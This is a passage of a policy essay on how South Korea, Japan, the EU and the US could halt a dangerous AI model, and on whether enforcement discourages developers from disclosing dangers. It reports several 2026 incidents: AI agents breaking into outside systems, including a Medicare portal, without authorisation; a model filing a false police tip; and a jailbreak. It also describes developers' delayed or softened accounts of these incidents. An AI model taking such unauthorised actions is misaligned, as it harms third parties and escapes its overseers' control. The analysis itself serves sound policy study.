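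Parliament has amended the Act since passing it, but the amendments did not change the maximum fine. The latest amendment renamed and enlarged the national AI committee and created a legal basis for AI research institutes, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Other parts took effect on 21 July 2026. They direct public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and support people who have difficulty using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

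### The representative of a foreign company

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign AI company with no address in South Korea must appoint a representative there if it meets any of the following thresholds, set out by the US International Trade Administration:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year;
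- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

A company may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order. According to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, the representative submits the results of the company's safety work, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps carry out the safety measures for those systems. This gives officials a contact inside the country, but the engineers and the model stay abroad. A company that appoints nobody risks the same fine of up to 30 million won, which is 0.003% of the revenue in the first threshold.

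### A first year of guidance

The ministry has hardly begun to enforce the Act. According to Shin & Kim, it announced a grace period of at least a year that covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. The day before the Act took effect, Digital Today reported that officials said they would investigate only in exceptional cases, involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. If someone had shown in mid-2026 that a model could help a user poison people, the ministry would have had to decide whether a danger that had not yet killed anyone was exceptional enough to investigate.

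South Korean officials have spent the AI Basic Act's first year answering questions about it instead of enforcing it. A help desk handled 552 consultations in its first ten weeks, and the ministry turned the most common questions into a casebook, according to Digital Today. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reported that the ministry also began an early review of the Act with industry, academics and civil society. None of these accounts mentions a fine or a corrective order. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reported that Amazon Web Services called the Korean approach a useful example for other countries, though AWS, as a large AI supplier, has reason to favor a law that is not yet enforced.

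The grace period ends in January 2027 unless the government extends it. In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked for more time because the ministry had not settled the detailed criteria. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026) also cites a survey of 101 start-ups, presented in parliament in January, in which only 2% had a compliance plan and were preparing to carry it out.

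### Why South Korea chose a light law, and who objects

The government wanted the law mainly to help the domestic AI industry grow, with basic safeguards. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, said the safety rules started from "the most basic level of global consensus". The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October 2025 that AI start-ups felt significant pressure from the power to investigate them. A lawmaker, Hwang Jeong-a, asked for a three-year grace period for these start-ups, Asia Economy reported.

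Start-ups fear being investigated more than being fined. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported the industry's worry that a single investigation could cripple a small company, which may have no legal department. The ministry responded with exceptions to investigations, for example when it already has enough evidence or when someone has complained for personal gain. Companies also complain that they cannot tell whether the Act covers them. "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation," the law professor Choi Kyoung-jin told Financial News (2026), citing the definition of high-impact AI.

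Other critics think the Act does too little. Lee (2025) reports in *S. Korea* that the draft decree was criticised for leaving AI "effectively unregulated", and that opponents objected to its narrow scope and delayed penalties. At a seminar in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans might argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so need not tell applicants that AI assessed them. At the same event, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, said that the Act did not deal adequately with compensation for victims or with dividing responsibility between a model's developer and the company running it. But Jeong also wanted the government to study the costs of new rules before adding any, as 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

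The government has mostly sided with the companies. On 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and should clarify companies' duties before adding to them. It did so because members of parliament and the government had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months. The committee made an exception for misuse that actually threatens people's lives, bodies or basic rights. If existing laws cannot deal with the threat, the government will quickly seek new legislation, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Even a quick law would take much longer than the US Commerce Department's action in June, which took hours. The committee also plans a task force on superintelligence, which is to propose ten additions to the national AI plan by June 2027.

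### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's Act mostly sets out duties for the government. It directs the government to fund research, train specialists, write guidelines and adopt a national AI plan, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), an unofficial English translation published by the Justice Ministry. The Act also creates an AI headquarters made up of the whole cabinet and chaired by the prime minister.

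Three articles are relevant when a model may be dangerous. Under Article 7, businesses that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures. Article 16 requires the government to analyse cases in which the misuse of AI has infringed citizens' rights, and to give companies guidance and advice based on its findings. Article 25 lets the headquarters ask anyone, including a private company, for help when it finds this particularly necessary.

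None of these articles lets officials enter a building, demand a document under threat of punishment or test a model without consent. The duty to cooperate carries no penalty, so its effect depends on how much a company wants to stay on good terms with the government. Article 16 is written mainly for harm that has already happened. It also allows other research into AI, so officials could study a dangerous model before anyone misused it, but they would have to ask the developer for access.

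Japan's Cabinet Office explained that the country lagged behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens were worried about it, so it wanted a law that would promote innovation and reduce risks alongside existing laws. The lawyer Gujima (2025) points out that those existing laws still apply to AI. For example, a 1995 statute makes it a crime to produce sarin, the gas a religious cult released on the Tokyo subway that year. The statute would apply to someone who used an AI model to make sarin, but it is unlikely to apply to a developer that had not intended to help.

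The Japanese Communist Party opposed the bill in parliament, arguing that it promoted AI without adequate regulation. Keidanren, the main business federation, had favoured voluntary guidelines and existing laws over new restrictions, and the final Act is much closer to its position. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* finds that Article 7 contains the only obligations on private companies, and calls them limited. Businesses might still object that the article does not define the measures they must cooperate with.

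### Administrative guidance and public naming

Japanese officials often use administrative guidance, a non-binding request to do or stop doing something. Companies usually comply because they expect to deal with the same ministry again, perhaps over a licence or a contract. But the Administrative Procedure Act requires compliance to be voluntary and forbids officials from treating a company worse for refusing.

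Guidance works better when the officials who issue it can follow it with an order. In June 2023 Japan's privacy regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data for training without consent, told it to explain in Japanese how it used personal data, and said it might take further measures. The regulator can issue binding orders under privacy law, and a company that disobeys one faces a fine of up to ¥100 million. The AI Promotion Act gives officials no power to issue such orders.

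In a more recent case, in January 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office asked the social network X, which offers xAI's chatbot Grok, to stop Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. The responsible minister, Kimi Onoda, said that the government would consider every option if the company did not improve. X tightened its restrictions that month, but it is hard to tell how much the Japanese request achieved, because regulators in several other countries were also pressing X, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok.

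The government can also name a company in public. The Act does not mention naming, but it lets the government provide information and take "other necessary measures", and according to press reports on the bill, officials were expected to name companies responsible for serious abuses. A public warning could lead Japanese banks, schools and manufacturers to drop a model within days, which might cost its developer far more than South Korea's maximum fine. The government would have to present the announcement as a warning to users, because naming a company to punish it for refusing guidance could break the Administrative Procedure Act. In the nerve-agent case, announcing that a particular model gives good instructions would also tell would-be poisoners which model to use.

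### A foreign model reported to be dangerous

Suppose researchers in Seoul and Tokyo report that an American developer's chatbot popular in both countries can guide someone through making a nerve agent.

The Korean ministry could contact the developer's representative and demand its risk assessments. If the ministry found that the developer had broken Article 32, it could order the developer to fix the safeguards or stop the violation. The developer might then have to withdraw the model from South Korea until it had complied. Officials could inspect the developer's Korean office, if it had one, but not its headquarters in California. During the grace period, the ministry would first have to treat the case as exceptional. If the developer ignored the order, the only penalty under the Act would be the small fine.

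South Korea has other laws that can affect a foreign service faster. In February 2025 its privacy regulator announced that new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek were suspended over concerns about personal data. DeepSeek had agreed to the suspension, and existing users could keep using the app. The privacy regulator would have no obvious reason to act against a model whose only risk came from its knowledge of chemistry. South Korea can also make internet providers block foreign websites that carry illegal material, including material that helps people commit crimes. Officials would have to justify blocking a whole chatbot over a small share of its answers.

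Japan's AI headquarters could ask the developer for an explanation and advise it to strengthen its safeguards or pause the service. Ministries could stop using the model, and the government could warn the public. Blocking access would be harder than in South Korea, because Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications. When the government asked internet providers to block three manga-piracy sites in 2018, lawyers objected on that ground, and a plan for a blocking law stalled. The AI Promotion Act would give the government no way to make the developer comply, though a developer with many Japanese customers would probably respond to the headquarters.

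## Whether enforcement power discourages candid disclosure

Companies may have less reason to hide things from a government that cannot punish AI developers, such as Japan's under its AI law. The argument is that a developer will tell officials less if it expects disclosure to lead to a halt or a fine. A regulator that can take models offline might therefore hear of fewer dangers than an institute that can only ask questions. The power to demand documents does not fully solve this problem, because officials have to know what to ask for.

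### When disclosure pays

Suppose a developer discovers that its model can guide a user through making a nerve agent. Let R be what the government's response would cost the company, for example in customers lost during a halt. Let G be the benefit of disclosing, such as expert help with the safeguards. Let q be the chance that the danger becomes known anyway, and P the extra penalty for concealing it.

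A developer that discloses pays R and gains G, so disclosure costs R − G. A developer that conceals the danger pays nothing if nobody finds out, but has a chance q of paying both R and P. On average, concealment costs q(R + P). Disclosure is therefore the cheaper choice when

G + qP > (1 − q)R

Suppose a developer finds a safety problem that would cost it 100 if the regulator learned of it, and disclosing the problem voluntarily reduces that cost by 10. If the developer conceals the problem, there is a 30% chance that the regulator finds out and adds a penalty of 50. Disclosure then costs 90 and concealment costs 45 on average, so the developer conceals. If the chance of discovery rises to 60% and the penalty to 100, disclosure still costs 90 but concealment costs 120 on average, so the developer discloses.

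With the same R and G, and no penalty for concealment, the developer would disclose only if q were above 90%. A penalty of 50 lowers that threshold to 60%, and a penalty of 100 lowers it to 45%. Small fines make almost no difference. If R were $100 million and G $10 million, the maximum fine of $1 million under California's SB 53 would lower the threshold only to 89%.

The calculation treats R as fixed, but the government will probably respond more strongly to a worse danger. Companies are therefore most tempted to conceal the findings that officials most need to hear about. R may also depend on who reports the problem, since officials may be gentler with a company that brings them a fix than with one that a rival has exposed.

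The calculation also treats the developer as one person with two choices. But many employees would know about the nerve-agent result, and some would care more about preventing a massacre than about the company's costs. The company could also disclose late, leave out details, describe the problem in the mildest terms, or avoid running tests whose results it might have to report.

### Aviation: immunity for people who report mistakes

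The FAA, the US aviation regulator, began a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. That August it arranged for NASA to receive the reports, because it expected people to report more if a separate agency protected their anonymity. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, can report a hazard or a mistake. NASA removes the details that identify people, passes urgent warnings to the FAA, and sends the reporter the strip of the form with their name on it as a time-stamped receipt.

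The FAA cannot use incident reports made to NASA to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents, but it can act on a violation it learns about in another way. A pilot can then avoid a fine or suspension by proving that they reported the incident to NASA within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

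The system has received more than 1.5 million reports since 1976, according to Boldmethod, a pilot-training site. That count doesn't show how many people would have kept quiet without the immunity. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites a 2004 finding by Congress's audit office that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring how well the system worked.

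A similar system could suit AI engineers who notice a near miss, such as an agent probing a network it was not supposed to touch. Protecting the company's identity would be harder. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that the details of an incident would often reveal which one was involved. The aviation immunity covers only punishment, so the FAA can still ground an aircraft if a report reveals a dangerous fault.

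### Pollution: inspections combined with leniency

Under its Audit Policy, launched in 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives the penalty if a facility promptly discloses a violation, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. The agency also gives a loose assurance that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm or may have posed an imminent and substantial danger. Between 1997 and 2003, nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations ranging from missing paperwork to illegal shipments of hazardous waste.

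Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement measures and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. In the terms of the calculation, enforcement probably raised q and immunity lowered R. The EPA sometimes combined the two deliberately, as when it wrote to small steel mills offering them a chance to use the policy before it and the states increased inspections.

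By contrast, *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, a 2006 study, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions made companies more likely to disclose violations. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used the policy but whose violations had come to light anyway. The comparison group may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Regulators often find violations by inspecting, so the companies in that group had probably faced many inspections too. Neither study could count violations that companies hid successfully.

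Toffel and Short also used Clean Air Act records to examine what happened after facilities disclosed violations. Regulators inspected those facilities less, especially ones with good compliance histories, and the facilities' compliance improved. In a later version of the work, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they concluded that the reduced scrutiny seemed justified. But the facilities chose to come forward, so some may already have been improving.

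The policy may work mainly for lesser problems. Toffel and Short cite earlier research by Pfaff and Sanchirico suggesting that companies did not report significant violations because the policy was a "bad deal" for them. An AI law modelled on the policy might encourage a developer to admit filing an incident report late, but the nerve-agent result would probably be too dangerous to qualify for leniency.

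Research on company accounts gives more support to the worry that enforcement discourages disclosure. Pfarrer and colleagues studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, including 170 that voluntarily corrected earnings figures after wrongdoing. Informal pressure from industry peers made companies more likely to come forward, while official penalties made them less likely. Correcting published earnings can lead to shareholder lawsuits, and in that respect it is closer to admitting to a dangerous model than reporting a missing pollution form is.

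### Cartels: a race to confess

In the United States, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess and cooperate can escape criminal charges, as can its cooperating employees, under a policy that the Justice Department revised in 1993. The other members get no such promise. Department officials reported that applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month after the revision.

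Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) examined about twenty years of the department's cartel cases. The number of cartels the department discovered rose soon after the 1993 change and later fell below its level before the change. This pattern is consistent with leniency first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging companies from forming new ones. Miller had to infer the second effect because nobody can count undiscovered cartels.

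Leniency for cartels works because each member knows that another might confess first. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has no accomplices, but its employees, cloud suppliers and outside testers may know about the problem. Rewarding whichever of them reports it first could put similar pressure on the company. A cartel member that receives leniency must also stop fixing prices. By the same logic, a developer that confessed could escape a fine but would still have to withdraw or fix the model.

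### Late reports by OpenAI and Anthropic

Three cases from 2026 show how long it can take for a developer to tell the people affected by its models' actions.

| | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
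| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | More than two months later | 7 October |

#### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

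OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. The company waited another 29 days to email the agency that runs Medicare, and used an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. In the email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed patients' records. The agency did not notice the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

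Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken too long. Fear of a halt order probably doesn't explain the delay, because Australia had no dedicated AI safety law. OpenAI may have worried about ordinary criminal law or its reputation, or it may just have been slow, as the government was in telling its own officials.

#### The Philadelphia tip

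Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model submitted a false tip on one of these pages, a police website for information about unsolved murders. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

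Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. It discovered the tip more than two months after it was sent, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). That leaves less than three weeks in which the company could have deliberately kept quiet.

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police. The company said in it that it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved in the cases described. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Such omissions can protect the victims as well as the developer.

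#### What prompted Anthropic to look

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack on 21 July prompted the search that uncovered the earliest of these cases. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its test runs, and by the next day it had identified all three organisations whose systems its models had entered. It notified them the following Monday, but was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account on 30 July.

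Anthropic had therefore missed incidents dating back to April that it could find within about a day of looking. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions, so q was probably low, yet Anthropic disclosed them anyway. The calculation would predict this only if the company expected a large benefit from openness or little punishment. The case also fits Pfarrer and colleagues' finding that pressure from others in an industry encourages disclosure.

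But quick disclosure is not always complete. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developer intends. In September, it called the models' actions misaligned, though within a narrow scope. Anthropic had altered a transcript to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the situation was not a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions. The change in description may reflect better evidence, but a regulator that relied on the July account would have started with the milder version.

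Some governments have responded to these disclosures with threats or lawsuits. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that an Australian inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's own alleged admissions. Other developers' lawyers may now advise them to publish less. It is too early to know whether they will, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish fewer disclosures from fewer incidents.

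### Brussels and Washington

The EU's experience is consistent with both sides of the argument. Constantin noted that the AI Office reportedly found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. The companies may have held back because they feared a fine, or they may have provided the minimum because nothing yet required more. In the second case, the Office needed its legal power to get a full answer. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that officials wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. If the voluntary documents did not answer this basic question, it is hard to argue that informal cooperation was enough.

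Mätzler called the Office's supervision "very cooperative" before its powers began in August. Comparing what the same companies told the Office before and after that date would provide useful evidence, but neither the Office nor the companies have published the documents.

In the United States, developers seem to have told the government more after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline in June. Anthropic promised earlier access to its models, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for officials, and in October Anthropic briefed the White House on its models' unintended actions.

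These examples are weak evidence that the shutdown made developers more candid. OpenAI and Anthropic were already sharing models with CAISI, President Trump had asked for early access before the shutdown, and both companies had other reasons to please the government. Letting officials test a model is also different from telling them about its worst failure. The Medicare breach happened a week after the shutdown, and OpenAI had not found it when it previewed GPT-5.6.

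The June case also does not show that a developer suffers for coming forward, because Amazon, not Anthropic, reported the jailbreak. A developer could conclude from the case that it should tell officials about a problem before a business partner does, or that it should tell its partners less.

### Possible remedies

#### Separating the tester from the enforcer

A government could let a body like AISI or CAISI receive developers' reports and leave enforcement to another agency. This works only if developers trust that body not to pass everything on to the enforcer. The draft House bill on CAISI goes furthest in protecting disclosures, since it would bar officials from regulating developers' related activities on the basis of what they tell the centre.

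That protection is too broad for the nerve-agent case. The aviation programme has a better rule, under which NASA passes urgent warnings to the FAA with the names removed. An AI testing body could keep ordinary near misses to itself but be required to pass on evidence of serious danger. Developers would still have a reason to hide their worst findings, so the government would need other ways to learn about them.

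#### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from punishment if it meets certain conditions. Suppose that 40 of the 100 in the first example is a fine, and the government waives it for developers that come forward. Disclosure now costs 50 instead of 90, while concealment still costs q × 150. The developer therefore discloses if q is above 1/3, instead of 0.6. At q = 0.3, just below the new threshold, it would still conceal.

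The law should waive the fine for a developer that reports its own violation, but keep the regulator's power to halt the model. Otherwise a developer could keep a dangerous model online by confessing. The waiver should not cover deliberate violations, and the developer should have to give up any profit it made from the violation. Without those conditions, a developer could launch a model it knew was unsafe, win customers and then avoid the fine by reporting itself.

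A regulator's promise of leniency does not stop victims from suing. Congress addressed this problem for cartels in 2004 by reducing the damages that leniency applicants have to pay if they cooperate with the victims. It could offer AI developers a similar reduction, though victims might fairly object to receiving less compensation in order to encourage disclosure.

#### Confidentiality

Keeping reports confidential makes disclosure less damaging by protecting trade secrets and reputations. It can also keep the nerve-agent result from people who might use it to poison others. But if Anthropic had told only a regulator about its July findings, other developers would have had less reason to search their own records, and the affected organisations might not have learned that their systems needed repair.

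The EU keeps developers' secrets confidential but lets the AI Office use them in enforcement. This protects the public better than a rule that stops officials from acting on what they learn, but it gives developers who mainly fear the regulator less reason to be candid. A law could limit the harm from secrecy by requiring the developer to warn victims promptly and the regulator to publish the lessons from each incident without the sensitive details.

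#### Penalties for silence

In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders that AI companies had "not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models. They argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. Toffel and Short's review of earlier research offers some support for this argument, citing studies which found that voluntary schemes, including some run by agencies with no power to punish, had very little effect.

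A penalty for silence raises P, but a company that expects its concealment to go undetected may ignore it. In the first example, with q at 0.3, the penalty would have to rise from 50 to more than 200 before disclosure became the company's better option. Whistleblower channels, inspections and government tests raise q, so they make a smaller penalty more effective. The duty to report also has to be clear. A developer cannot easily follow a rule to report "serious" incidents if nobody has decided whether a hack that does little damage is serious.

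A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can also give the company a reason not to look for incidents. In two of the three cases above, a 72-hour deadline would not have helped for about the first two months, because the developer did not yet know what its agent had done. Regulators could require developers to log agents' actions, monitor them in real time and search old records after a rival reports a new kind of failure. They could then fine a developer that failed to look and reduce the fine for one that searched thoroughly and reported what it found.

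## Open-weight, foreign and internally used models

A government may fail to stop a dangerous model even if it learns of the danger in time and has the legal power to order a halt. People may already have downloaded copies, the developer may be in another country, or the developer may be using the model only within the company, where a law written for products on sale may not apply.

| | Who receives the order | What they can stop | What may keep running |
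|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Developer, hosting sites, cloud companies, app makers | New downloads and hosted services | Copies people have already downloaded |
| Foreign model | Local representative, app stores, internet providers, chip exporters | Most access from inside the country, and some future training | The service everywhere else |
| Model used only inside the company | Developer | Everything, if the law applies | The model itself, if the law does not apply |

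### Open-weight models

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published, because each download is a complete copy that works without contacting the developer. In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its Hugging Face page. Other users re-uploaded the files, and anyone who already had them could keep using them.

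Users also modify open-weight models after their release. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Within about a week, users of Hugging Face had published more than 500 modified versions, according to the site's chief executive. Officials who wanted to stop R1 would have had to decide which versions their order covered. Anthropic dealt with the Fable 5 jailbreak by adding a classifier on its own servers, but DeepSeek couldn't have repaired the copies of R1 that others held. It could only have published a safer version and hoped that people would switch to it.

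The AI Act is therefore most useful before the developer publishes the weights. Its open-source exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developers of those models must assess and reduce the risks just as OpenAI must. The Act does not forbid them to publish the weights, but if tests showed that a stranger could remove the safeguards in an afternoon, a developer would struggle to argue that the safeguards had reduced the risk. Companies that signed the Code of Practice must also judge whether the risks are acceptable before deploying a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

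#### What a withdrawal or recall can still do

The AI Act's definition of a recall, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, suits physical products better than files. An owner who returns a recalled car no longer has it, but someone who "returns" a file still has a copy that the developer cannot disable.

Article 93 also lets the Commission make requests only to providers. It could ask the developer to delete its download page, shut down its own hosted version and warn the business customers it knows about. But the developer may be unable to cancel the rights of people who already have the model, because many open-weight models use the Apache licence, which is irrevocable.

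Other companies can do more to limit the model's spread:

- Hosting sites can delete the weights and block new uploads. The EU's Digital Services Act sets out how they must respond to an order to remove illegal content, but the power to issue the order has to come from another law. Officials would have to argue that weights withdrawn under the AI Act are illegal content, which is an untested argument.
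- Cloud companies can remove the model from the menus of ready-made models they offer. They often don't know what a customer runs on a rented machine.
- App makers can replace the model in their products. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's weights is the provider of an AI system, and authorities can order it to withdraw that system if it breaks the rules for systems. It takes on the duties of a model provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

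American export controls generally do not cover published technology and software. The Commerce Department could try to stop a developer from sending unpublished weights abroad, but it would probably lose that power once the weights were public.

#### How far Chinese models have spread in the United States

In April 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees began investigating American companies that build products on Chinese models, starting with Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among the Chinese developers. In a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, the chairs accepted that companies choose these models because they are capable, cheap and easy to customise (quoted in *House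 Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

The House chairs published their report on 20 November. They found that start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, and warned that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models as an alternative.

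The examples of a few well-known companies show that an order to stop using a Chinese open-weight model would have to reach many businesses that have built it into their products. Some of them would need time to find and test a replacement. If the model could help someone make a nerve agent, these businesses would also be the wrong target, since a person trying to make one is unlikely to use Airbnb's booking assistant. The examples are too few to establish what share of American AI use depends on Chinese weights.

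### Foreign developers

In most countries, every frontier model comes from abroad. The EU or South Korea can force an American developer out of its market, but the model will keep running in California.

#### Local representatives

The EU requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out the provider's duties there. Developers of open-weight models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. The representative keeps the technical documentation, answers the AI Office's questions, and must resign and inform the Office if the provider breaches its obligations. This gives officials a local contact but no control over the model, as in South Korea. The Commission could fine the provider, though it might have trouble collecting from a company with no assets or customers in Europe.

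A foreign developer can also try to stay out of the EU. The Chinese company Tencent, for example, has published models under a licence that excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Under the Commission's guidelines, the original developer remains responsible for a model that others build into their products unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. If a European company ignores the exclusion and sells a product built on the model, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The AI Office could then hold a company within its reach responsible, but that company may know little about how the developer trained the model.

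#### Bans and what happened after them

Italy has twice used data protection law against a foreign chatbot. In one case, in March 2023, its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT and restored access about four weeks later, after making changes.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italy with other European countries and found that Italians' use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose significantly after the ban. They also found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, though their later study of more programmers found mixed effects on output. The ban interrupted access, but some users quickly found a way back, and someone looking for nerve-agent instructions would have more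 reason than most to do the same.

In January 2025 the regulator took similar action against DeepSeek, which had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but people could still download the weights from Hugging Face. This was a reasonable result for a privacy regulator, because an Italian company that runs the weights on its own server does not send its users' data to China. It would be a poor result if the danger came from information the model could provide.

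A government can ban a model from its own devices more easily than it can ban it for everyone, because it needs no special law to choose its own software. In February 2025 Australia told its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices, but everyone else in the country could continue to use them.

The United States has a stronger power over foreign software. Under rules based on the 2019 executive order on information technology, the Commerce Department can prohibit dealings in technology from countries such as China and Russia. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans and, later, from updating it. Kaspersky closed its American business, but people who already had the software could lawfully keep using it. Commerce could try to ban a Chinese developer's app or paid service in the same way. A ban on using free model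 weights would be harder to defend, because the exception for "informational materials" might protect them.

#### Chips and cloud computing

A government that cannot give orders to a foreign developer may be able to give orders to the developer's suppliers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could still use the chips by renting time in data centres elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. By controlling the chips, the Commerce Department seems to have avoided the dispute over whether using a computer remotely counts as an export, since shipping physical goods abroad plainly does.

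The rule applies to the companies that sell or install the chips, not to the Chinese developers. The rule can slow the training of new models and make it harder to serve existing ones to millions of people, but it does not affect weights that are already public. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely lost access to the chips.

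Mahmood (2026), who testified to the House Select Committee on China in April, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If the US government halted an American model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent, a Chinese model with the same ability might appear about seven months later, perhaps with open weights. The halt would give the authorities that time to restrict the ingredients and prepare hospitals.

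Chip controls also work slowly and incompletely. Smugglers have moved restricted chips into China, Chinese companies make their own chips, and developers keep finding ways to train good models with less computing power. According to CyberScoop, the House committee's 2025 report on DeepSeek called for stronger export controls but also for the government to prepare for them to fail.

China's government has the most direct power over Chinese developers. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a company to suspend a service it offers to the public for serious violations. A foreign government with evidence that a Chinese model is dangerous might get a faster result by sharing that evidence with Beijing than by restricting chips, provided it trusted Beijing not to exploit the danger itself.

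### Models used only inside the company

A developer has complete control of a model it has never released, and can shut it down, cut off its internet access or limit which employees use it. It is unclear whether the law lets anyone order the developer to take these steps. This matters because companies may use their best models long before selling them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public.

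Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* that lawyers were already asking in April 2025 whether the AI Act applied during a model's development. The question became urgent after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests. On 18 September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also broken into the systems of three companies, partly by guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise. By October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about their incidents, which made the Act's scope a practical problem for both the Office and the companies.

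#### What the Act provides

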